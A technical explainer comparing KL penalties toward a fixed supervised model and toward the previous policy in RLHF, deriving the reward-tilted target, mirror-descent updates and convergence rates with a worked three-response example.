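# KL penalties toward the previous policy and toward a fixed supervised model: mirror descent versus a regularised objective

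## The two KL penalties and what each is measured from

In reinforcement learning for language models, a KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalises a model according to how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Two such penalties are common, and a single training run often contains both. One uses the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from, which stays fixed for the whole run. The other uses the model as it stood just before the current update, so its reference changes during training. Their formulas look nearly the same, but the penalty toward the fixed model changes which model is optimal. Provided each update is exact, the penalty toward the previous model affects only how training reaches the highest reward.

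### Prompts, policies and learned rewards

A language model takes a text prompt and generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response is the probability of the whole response. So for each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, this mapping from prompts to distributions is called a policy and written π(y|x).

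Once a model has learned to predict text in general, its further training usually has three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes them in statistical terms, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains to imitate them. The result is the supervised model, π0.

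In the second stage people compare responses instead of writing them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and from such rankings a separate network, the reward model, learned to give any prompt and response a number, r(x,y). The usual assumption is that a labeller prefers response y to response y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)])).

A reward gap of 1 then means that labellers pick the better response 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

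The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward E[r], which is the average score of its responses.

The reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited sample of judgements from people who do not always agree (InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time). Its score is therefore a proxy reward, as distinct from the true reward, which is the quality the score is supposed to track. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early demonstration of how the two can diverge. The researchers optimised a range of policies against one reward model to different degrees, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation,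 people rated the summaries less favourably than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward stops raising the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies it when a model learns so much from a reward that it gets worse outside its training distribution. Observing over-optimisation requires some access to the true reward, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. The score from such a model is called the gold reward.

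### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

with the sum running over all responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a reference model gives one response probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and a new policy gives each of them 0.5. Then

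KL(new‖reference) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(reference‖new) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637.

The first figure is large because the new policy produces one response half the time, while the reference produces it only once in a hundred times. If that response becomes rarer still under the reference, the first figure grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Because of this asymmetry, what is commonly called the "KL distance" is not strictly a distance, as Lambert points out.

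From here on, the new policy comes first, as in KL(π‖reference). This order penalises most heavily the responses that are common under the new policy but rare under the reference. It is also convenient because KL(π‖reference) is the average of log π(y|x) minus log reference(y|x) over responses drawn from π, which reinforcement learning already generates.

### One problem, or a sequence of problems

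For a given prompt, the two rules are as follows.

**Fixed anchor:** choose π to maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖π0).

**Per-iteration penalty:** let π_{t+1} be the π that maximises E[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

In both objectives, E[r] is the expected reward under the policy π being chosen. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat of divergence from the supervised model. For divergence from the previous policy, that amount is 1/η, so a larger step size η allows a larger move.

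The KL penalty toward the fixed supervised model defines a single optimisation problem, whose solution is the supervised model reweighted by exponentiated reward. An algorithm may need many updates to approach this solution, but the updates don't change it. The penalty toward the previous policy instead defines a sequence of problems, in which the solution to each becomes the reference for the next. Solving one of these problems is a step of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, and the penalty's overall effect depends on where the whole sequence leads.

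The two penalties differ for a policy that stays where it is. After many updates, π_t may be far from π0. With the fixed anchor, the penalty at π_t is β KL(π_t‖π0), which covers all of that divergence and would shrink if the policy moved back toward π0. With the per-iteration penalty, it is zero, since KL(π_t‖π_t) = 0. Each update resets the reference to the current policy, so earlier movement is no longer penalised. At t = 0 the two problems are the same, with 1/η in place of β, and from the second update on they have different references.

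### Where the two came from

The fixed anchor comes from work on sequence generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make its output follow rules of music theory. They did not trust hand-written rewards enough to optimise them alone, so they kept a frozen copy of the trained network, p, and maximised E[r]/c − KL(q‖p) over the new policy q. Multiplying by c gives the fixed-anchor objective with β = c. They contrasted their method with the earlier Ψ-learning, which uses the previous iteration's policy as its reference and so still solves the original reinforcement learning problem, but with more cautious updates.

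Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from people. They subtracted β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] from the learned reward, where ρ was the language model that π started as. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is β KL(π‖ρ). They wanted the term to preserve variety in the output and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The term therefore helped define those tasks, and removing it would change which policy is best. The summarisation and InstructGPT papers kept the same term but used the supervised model as ρ. The stated purpose in the InstructGPT paper was to mitigate over-optimisation.

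The per-iteration penalty instead keeps each new policy close to the current one, because data gathered with the current policy gives a good estimate of another policy's expected reward only when the two are close. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games. They proved that a new policy's expected reward is at least this estimate minus a constant times its largest KL divergence, over all situations, from the current policy. Maximising that lower bound at every iteration can therefore never reduce the expected reward. The theoretical constant makes the steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence per update. The policies within this limit form the "trust region".

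*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) simplified this into PPO, which became the usual algorithm for training language models on human feedback. The paper tested a KL penalty and a "clipped" objective, which removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probability beyond a narrow band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Both versions measure change from the policy before the update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the best clipping setting averaged 0.82 and the best KL penalty setting 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. The reward in these tasks was the simulator's own score rather than a proxy the policy could exploit, so the limits on each update were there to make learning work.

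TRPO and the KL version of PPO put the old policy first, as KL(π_old‖π). In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) put the new policy first, a form they derived from the optimisation literature. The order matters little for the small updates these methods make. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that PPO with a penalty in either direction is approximately equivalent to mirror descent. All these papers also write the objective with advantages in place of rewards. An advantage is the value of an action minus the average value under the current policy. When a policy makes only one choice per prompt, that average is a constant, so subtracting it does not change which policy maximises the objective.

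### Why one training run often contains both

Ziegler and colleagues, the summarisation team and the InstructGPT team all optimised their penalised rewards with PPO. Their runs have two reference policies, because the penalty toward π0 is part of the reward PPO maximises, while PPO's clipping limits each update relative to π_t. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the first to counter exploitation of the reward model and the second to keep optimisation stable. *OR Else* (2026) also distinguishes the frozen reference from the policy that generated the current batch. Although clipping is not literally a KL penalty, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) showed in *KLip-PPO* that its gradient is exactly that of a KL penalty between successive policies whose coefficient varies from sample to sample.

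The two penalties also overlap in their effects. Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's implicit penalty toward a recent policy, which is meant to control how fast the policy changes, also makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Over a run of fixed length, a small step size can therefore look much like a penalty toward the initial policy.

Shared notation adds to the confusion. The PPO paper and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) use β for the coefficient of the penalty toward the previous policy, while Ziegler and colleagues use it for the penalty toward the fixed model. Both the PPO paper and Ziegler and colleagues describe ways of adjusting β during training to hit a target KL, but the target is the size of one update in PPO and the total divergence from the starting model in Ziegler and colleagues. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025)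 labels the fixed pretrained model π_θold, which is the PPO paper's symbol for the policy before the update.

The meaning of "trust region" has shifted in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for instance, says that the KL term toward the supervised model "acts as a trust-region penalty". The term partly fits because TRPO keeps the policy where its estimate of the expected reward is reliable, and a fixed anchor keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. But TRPO makes a fresh estimate from new data after each update, which justifies moving the region. A reward model trained once on responses from the supervised model does not become more reliable elsewhere when the policy moves there.

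According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 still penalise divergence from a reference model, which is usually static but can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Some large runs have dropped this penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites successful training of reasoning models with ordinary PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL regularisation. In such reports, "no KL" means no penalty toward a fixed reference model, but ordinary PPO still clips each update relative to the previous policy.

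### A running example

InstructGPT's training environment presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Liu and colleagues call this a contextual bandit. In practice, the policy chooses one token at a time, and implementations such as the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spread the KL penalty over the tokens and give the reward at the end. The log-probabilities of the tokens sum to the log-probability of the response, so the token log-ratios also sum to the log-ratio of the response. Until stated otherwise, a whole response is a single action, and a policy can be any probability distribution over responses.

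In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. A is the mediocre answer that the supervised model usually gives, and B is a better one. C is a rare answer that the reward model scores highest even though it is the worst of the three.

| Response | Probability under π0 | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

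## The fixed anchor: a penalty that defines its own target

In the running example, exactly one policy maximises the fixed-anchor objective, and a short calculation gives that policy without training. The calculation works for any prompt and any bounded reward. It also gives the exact amount by which every other policy scores below this maximum.

### Deriving the best policy

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written in full, the objective is

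J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)].

Both sums are averages over the same policy, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log [π(y) / π0(y)] − r(y)/β }.

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to 1. They add up to Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β). Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

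π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and replacing the denominator with Zπ*(y) turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z. For any other policy,

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

Training with a fixed anchor therefore amounts to minimising a divergence from π*. The penalty uses the KL divergence from π0, while the shortfall uses the KL divergence from π*. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formulas for the best policy and its value but uses η for 1/β, so its η is not a step size. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Here it is called the reward-tilted target, and 1/β, which multiplies the reward in the exponent, is called the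 tilt.

Rearranging the formula for π* shows why the best policy does not simply choose the response with the highest reward. For every response that π0 can produce,

r(y) − β log [π*(y) / π0(y)] = β log Z.

The left side is the reward minus the penalty for making that response more likely. At the optimum it is the same for every response, so moving probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective.

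With β = 1, the calculation for the running example is as follows.

| Response | Probability under π0 | exp(proxy reward) | Product | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| B | 0.29 | 2.718 | 0.788 | 0.505 |
| C | 0.01 | 7.389 | 0.074 | 0.047 |

The products sum to Z = 1.562. The expected proxy reward rises from 0.31 under π0 to 0.60 under π*, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. The objective reaches log 1.562 = 0.446.

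We can check the identity with a policy that always answers B. Its expected reward is 1 and its divergence from π0 is log(1/0.29) = 1.238, so its objective is −0.238, which is 0.684 below the maximum. Its divergence from π* is log(1/0.505), also 0.684, matching the gap. Always answering C earns the highest proxy reward, 2, but its objective is −2.605, much lower than the untrained model's 0.31.

### What the target inherits from the supervised model

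Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π0(y) / π0(y′)] × exp([r(y) − r(y′)] / β).

When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was under π0. Suppose the reward is 1 for any text that contains the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. The target gives more probability to texts that contain the word than the supervised model does, but keeps their proportions relative to one another. Without the penalty, a policy that repeats one sentence about Paris forever gets the same reward as any other policy that always mentions Paris.

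π0 still affects how common each response is when rewards differ. A response that is m times rarer than another under π0 needs a reward advantage of β log m to become equally common. In the example, C is 70 times rarer than A under π0, so at β = 1 it would need an advantage of 4.25. Its advantage is only 2, so A remains more than nine times as common as C.

Rewards affect the ratio only through the gaps between them, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the target. Their scale does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lambert mentions a training codebase that uses a constant β of 0.05, but whether that penalty is weak or strong depends on the size of the reward gaps.

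π* and π0 give nonzero probability to exactly the same responses, as Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. This restriction matters less for language models because their output layer gives every token some probability, as Korbak points out in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*. In practice, the penalty limits how much more likely a response can become. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, no response can be more than exp(R/β) times as likely under π* as under π0. In the example at β = 1 that factor is 7.4, so a response that π0 produces once in a billion attempts would stay rarer than one in a hundred million.

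The formula contains π0, the reward and β, but no learning rate, batch size or number of updates, so the target does not depend on the optimiser. One can even sample from π* without training anything. This means drawing a response y from π0, keeping it with probability exp([r(y) − r_max]/β), where r_max is the highest reward, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. The kept responses follow π* exactly. The example needs about five draws for each response kept at β = 1, and about 83 at β = 0.2. Training is a way to avoid this repeated sampling, which quickly becomes impractical when good responses are rare.

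A real network may be unable to represent π*, or its training may stop early. The identity then gives how far the policy's objective falls below the maximum. At β = 1, the shortfall is only 0.048 for a policy that never produces C but keeps A and B in the target's proportions, and 3.05 for one that always produces C. Lambert describes a KL with the trained policy first as "mode-seeking" and contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the KL in the other order and so penalises a model for missing anything in its data.

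The same structure holds token by token. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) states the identity for sequences of decisions, where the shortfall is β times the divergence between whole trajectories. For text, the target's probability for a next token is the supervised model's probability multiplied by Z(prefix plus token) / Z(prefix), where Z(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over π0's completions of the prefix. This factor depends on every completion that could follow, so an ordinary opening word can gain probability if the answers that begin with it tend to score well.

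### How far the target can be from π0

Because π* maximises the objective, it does at least as well as π0, whose penalty is zero:

E*[r] − β KL(π*‖π0) ≥ E0[r],

where E* and E0 are averages under π* and π0. Rearranging gives

KL(π*‖π0) ≤ (E*[r] − E0[r]) / β ≤ R/β.

So the target's divergence from the supervised model is at most the reward range divided by β, however inaccurate the reward model is. At β = 1 in the example, this bound is 2 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.15 nats. Smaller values of β move the target further from the supervised model.

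| β | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | KL(π*‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.643 | 0.342 | 0.015 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.834 | 1.83 | 3.58 |

As β grows, the exponents approach zero and π* approaches π0, so there is little to learn. Liu proves that if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the effective episode length is H steps, the reference policy is within H³/(8β) of the optimum before training on any data.

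As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. Responses that tie for the highest reward keep the proportions they had under π0, whereas when β is exactly zero, every mixture of them is equally good. The ceiling R/β grows without bound, but the divergence approaches a finite limit, the logarithm of 1 over the probability that π0 gives to the top-scoring responses. In the example, this is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Exact updates with the per-iteration penalty, starting at π0, pass through the same family of distributions, and the tilt increases with each update.

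A fixed anchor still allows a policy that mostly produces C. When β is below about 0.30, C is the target's most common response, even though π0 almost never produces it.

### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak defends an interpretation of the formula, developed with Ethan Perez, in which reinforcement learning with this penalty is a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. Here the prior is π0, the evidence is an imagined observation that the response is good, and the likelihood of that evidence is exp(r(y)/β). Likelihoods cannot exceed 1, so one first subtracts the highest reward from all the rewards, which does not change the target. The posterior is then π*.

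This is literally true if, for example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1. Then π* is the supervised model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A reward model fitted to human comparisons does not estimate the log-probability of any such event, so treating exp(r/β) as a likelihood is a choice, and β sets how heavily the evidence counts. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the claim that π* is what a rational reasoner would believe is much better supported in the first.

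The shortfall identity also has a Bayesian counterpart in variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the closest member. The method maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. In this notation, the bound is J(π)/β, the log-probability is log Z, and the gap between them is KL(π‖π*).

This view separates two possible problems in training: a bad target and a policy that is far from its target. Researchers can inspect a target before training a policy towards it by discarding and redrawing samples, as described above.

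The Bayesian equivalence is exact only when the policy controls every outcome. Suppose a model can make either a safe query to an external tool, which always earns a reward of 1, or a gamble, which earns 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. At β = 1, conditioning on a good outcome multiplies the prior probability of the safe query by e, about 2.7, and that of the gamble by 0.05e¹⁰ + 0.95, about 1,100. The posterior puts much more weight on the gamble because it also conditions on the tool's reply being lucky. The KL-regularised objective averages over the replies first and multiplies the gamble's probability by only e^0.5, about 1.6. Liu describes the exact posterior as risk-seeking and notes that the number of samples needed to learn it can be exponential in H/β. Reinforcement learning aims for the best approximation to this posterior that leaves the environment's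 behaviour unchanged.

### Is closeness to π0 a goal or a stopgap?

The Bayesian account makes the penalty look principled, but readers of Korbak's original post disputed whether it is. Korbak objects to maximising reward alone because it allows the policy to put all its probability on a single response. In Korbak's view, better exploration would not help, because "the optimal policy itself is the problem".

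A commenter whom Korbak quotes called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and thought it better to state more accurately what one cares about and optimise that. For example, if a user wants ten varied answers, the reward can include variety. The commenter still saw two uses for a KL term: it keeps the policy exploring, and it makes the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. The second use, which assumes a regularly updated reward model, applies to a moving reference as much as to a fixed one.

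Another commenter objected that collapsing onto a bad response is clearly a failure, but collapsing onto the best one may not be. For someone who needs the shortest path through a maze, a single correct answer is better than a spread of good ones. By contrast, a commenter who doubted that feedback would ever be good enough to reward actually telling the truth saw staying close to existing data as an important protection. They added that if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, a conditioned version of the original distribution is exactly what one should want.

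In replies, Korbak gives several reasons for closeness. Web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, in which case training only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to be accurate for similar text. A Bayesian also should not trust a reward model blindly. Both reasons would matter much less if the reward were perfect, so they support the stopgap view at least as well as the alternative. Korbak also suggests that the human knowledge, reasoning and values recorded in text might be worth preserving for their own sake, which would still be a reason for closeness if the reward were perfect. Korbak finally calls the disagreement a "philosophical difference" over whether a language model is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. If it is a decision-maker, closeness may matter only as a means to some other goal.

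In the ratio formula, two responses with equal reward keep the relative probability they had under π0, and a response that is rare enough under π0 can stay unlikely even if its reward is higher. Someone who wants this even with a perfect reward must believe that π0 has some property that optimising the reward should not change. That is easier to believe of variety in wording than of the frequency of factual errors, but the penalty does not distinguish between them. The argument about web text also applies less directly when the anchor is a supervised model, because fine-tuning has already shifted that model away from web text and towards a particular set of demonstrations.

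Recent practice fits the stopgap view when developers can check the reward. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models, both trained to use tools, have no KL penalty toward a reference model. Lambert also considers automatically verified rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. In TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a terminal, Lambert's team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. These are all tasks for decision-makers in Korbak's sense, so the results don't show what is best for a general conversational model trained on human judgements.

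### Why the target is quick to learn

Finding π* takes less data than finding a policy that maximises reward alone. Theorists measure this by the number of samples an algorithm needs before its policy is within ε of the optimum. Without regularisation, that number typically grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. Several results from 2025 and 2026 show that it grows only as 1/ε when the objective includes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference.

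The reason is that the KL term makes the objective curved near its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. In the running example at β = 1, suppose training uses an estimate of B's reward that is too high by 0.1. The resulting policy produces B 53 per cent of the time instead of 50, and by the identity its shortfall is 0.00125. With an error of 0.2, the shortfall is 0.0050, four times as much. In general, a small error f(y) in the estimated rewards lowers the objective by about Var(f)/(2β), with the variance taken over responses drawn from π*. Averaging n noisy observations reduces f² in proportion to 1/n, so the shortfall also falls as 1/n.

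Without the KL term there is no such rounding, and the policy always chooses the response with the higher estimated reward. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1 and the estimates put them in the wrong order, it chooses the worse one and loses the full 0.1. The loss is proportional to the estimation error itself, which falls only as 1/√n.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a learner that chooses responses and observes noisy rewards. Their algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain reward estimates, then follows the reward-tilted policy for the inflated rewards. Regret is the total shortfall over all T rounds, and they prove a bound on it proportional to log T, where an earlier bound grew as √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The new bound is also proportional to 1/β and to the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, which must include the real one. Unlike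 previous work with comparable rates, it does not require the reference policy to cover all the good responses in advance.

Hao and colleagues study learning from a fixed dataset and obtain the 1/ε rate for a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. The guarantee for their simplest algorithm contains a factor of exp(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For five steps at β = 1, that factor is e³⁰, about ten trillion, so the fast rate alone would be of little use. A second algorithm removes the exponential factor by deliberately underestimating rewards where data is scarce. Both algorithms need data that covers the actions π* would take. If the reference policy generated the data, some coverage is automatic, because π* takes only actions that the reference policy could also take.

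Liu determines the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner can query a simulator. With K combinations of situation and action and an effective horizon of H steps, the number of samples is of order

K H³ / (ε × max{ε, β}),

plus a smaller term, and over a wide range of ε no algorithm can do better. When ε is larger than β, this is the familiar 1/ε² rate. When ε is smaller than β, it is the faster 1/ε rate, and the saving is a factor of β/ε. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the regularised problem therefore needs about a tenth of the data. In simulations on a small decision problem, the error fell as 1/√n at first and as 1/n after the predicted crossover. Liu's theorem assumes that the rewards are known and the environment's behaviour is not, which is the reverse of ordinary text generation, where appending a token has a certain result and the reward has to be learned. For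 single-choice problems like the running example, Liu cites earlier work that found the same two regimes.

Zhao and colleagues link their theory to the observation that large language models improve after only tens of thousands of samples or a few thousand training steps. Curvature may contribute to this, but the connection is loose because developers judge improvement by reward or benchmark scores, while all of these theorems measure the shortfall from π* on an objective that includes the penalty.

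The theorems do not reduce the number of samples needed to find the unregularised optimum, as Liu shows by considering a penalty used only for that purpose. With a uniform reference policy over |A| actions, the regularised and unregularised optima can differ by as much as βH log|A|, so guaranteeing an error below ε requires a β of about ε/(H log|A|). This β is smaller than ε, which returns the problem to the slow regime, where the number of samples grows as 1/ε².

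## The per-iteration penalty: each update as a mirror descent step

Optimisation theorists have studied updates like those of the per-iteration penalty since the 1980s, under the name mirror descent. The name comes from minimisation, but people also use it for maximising a reward.

### From gradient ascent to mirror descent

Gradient ascent raises a function f by moving a short way in the direction in which f increases fastest:

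x_{t+1} = x_t + η∇f(x_t).

The same step solves a small optimisation problem. Replace f with its linear approximation at x_t, subtract a penalty for distance, and let x_{t+1} be the x that maximises

⟨∇f(x_t), x − x_t⟩ − (1/2η)‖x − x_t‖².

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching coordinates and add". The penalty is there because the linear approximation is accurate only near x_t. Setting the derivative to zero recovers the gradient step.

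Mirror descent keeps this recipe but allows other ways of measuring distance. As Tomar and colleagues explain, one picks a strongly convex function ψ, called the mirror map, and measures how far ψ at the new point lies above its tangent at the old one:

D(x, x_t) = ψ(x) − ψ(x_t) − ⟨∇ψ(x_t), x − x_t⟩.

This is a Bregman divergence. If ψ is half the squared length of x, then D is half the squared distance and the method is ordinary gradient ascent, with a projection when x has to stay inside some region. For probability distributions the usual choice is the negative entropy, ψ(π) = Σ π(y) log π(y). Its gradient has entries log π(y) + 1, and since π and π_t both sum to 1, most of the terms cancel:

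D(π, π_t) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log π_t(y) = KL(π‖π_t).

The expected reward Σ π(y) r(y) is already linear in the probabilities, so replacing it with a linear approximation changes nothing. Maximising E[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) is therefore exactly one mirror descent step.

The choice of divergence has a large effect on the running example. With squared distance and η = 1, the first step adds the proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the probabilities of A, B and C and then finds the nearest valid distribution, which gives B 0.14 and C 0.86. The second step puts everything on C. With the KL, the first step only raises C from 0.01 to 0.047. Squared distance depends on differences between probabilities, so it penalises a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 as much as a rise from 0.29 to 0.39. The KL penalises the first rise more heavily because it depends on ratios, and going from 0.01 to 0.11 is an elevenfold increase.

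### The update and its unrolled form

The algebra that gave the reward-tilted target works for any reference policy. With π_t in place of π0 and 1/η in place of β, it gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(ηr(y)).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + ηr(y) − log Z_t. Each update adds η times the reward to the log-probability of every response and then renormalises.

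The second update multiplies by exp(ηr) again, so π_2 is proportional to π0 exp(2ηr), and in general

π_t(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(ηt r(y)).

After t exact steps of size η, the tilt is ηt, so four steps of size 1 give the same policy as forty steps of size 0.1. If the step size varies, the tilt is the sum of the step sizes.

The table shows the first four steps of the running example with η = 1. Its last column is a theoretical limit on the gap, derived below.

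| t | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Gap to the maximum of 2 | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 1.69 | – |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.552 | 0.382 | 1.32 | 0.68 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.643 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 1.15 |

B gains probability for two updates and then loses it, although its reward is 1 throughout. An update raises a response's probability only if its reward is above (log Z_t)/η, a threshold that is never below the current average reward. In the first three updates the threshold is 0.45, 0.77 and 1.14. C raises the average as it becomes more common, and by the third update the threshold is above B's reward.

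### How fast the expected reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a short proof that exact updates reach the highest reward and show how fast they do so. For a single prompt, let r* be the highest reward, p_t the total probability that π_t gives to the responses that earn it, and J_t the expected reward under π_t.

The update multiplies the probability of every optimal response by exp(ηr*)/Z_t, so

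log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = ηr* − log Z_t.

For any response, the log-ratio of new to old probability is ηr(y) − log Z_t. Averaging this over responses drawn from the new policy gives

KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) = ηJ_{t+1} − log Z_t.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z_t:

η(r* − J_{t+1}) = log(p_{t+1}/p_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) ≤ log(p_{t+1}/p_t).

In the first step of the example, log(p_1/p_0) = log 4.73 = 1.55 and the KL is 0.15. The difference, 1.40, is the gap in the table.

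The inequality means that if the policy is still far from optimal after a step, that step must have multiplied the probability of the optimal responses by a large factor. This cannot go on for long, because the probability cannot exceed 1. Adding up the inequalities for the first t steps, the logarithms cancel in pairs and leave

η × (sum of the gaps after steps 1 to t) ≤ log(p_t/p_0) ≤ log(1/p_0).

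The gap also never grows. Staying at π_t costs no penalty and earns J_t, so the maximiser π_{t+1} must earn at least as much. The latest gap is therefore the smallest of the t gaps, and no larger than their average:

r* − J_t ≤ log(1/p_0) / (ηt).

For several prompts, the same bound holds with log(1/p_0) averaged over the prompts. The bound applies to the current policy, so there is no need to average the policies from the whole run.

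Starting from a poor policy raises the bound on the number of steps surprisingly little, because the bound depends on p_0 only through its logarithm. If π0 produces an optimal response once in a hundred attempts, log(1/p_0) is 4.6. If it does so once in a million attempts, log(1/p_0) is 13.8, so the bound is three times as large even though p_0 is ten thousand times smaller. But an exact update uses the reward of every possible response, including ones the policy almost never generates. In practice, training uses only sampled responses, and inexact steps can behave quite differently.

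The bound is loose late in training. After ten steps in the example, it allows a gap of 0.46, while the real gap is about 0.0013. By then only B competes with C, and each step divides the ratio of B's probability to C's by e because their rewards differ by 1. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) proves that the gap typically shrinks geometrically in the later stages, at a rate set by the difference Δ between the best and second-best actions. It also gives a lower bound for single-decision problems to show that the rate does depend on Δ. When many responses score almost as well as the best one, Δ is tiny and the geometric phase begins late. The 1/t bound is more informative in that case because it does not involve Δ.

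### Where the sequence ends

The unrolled policy is the reward-tilted target with ηt in place of 1/β, so increasing t has the same effect as shrinking β towards zero. For any step size, the sequence converges to π0 restricted to the highest-reward responses and renormalised.

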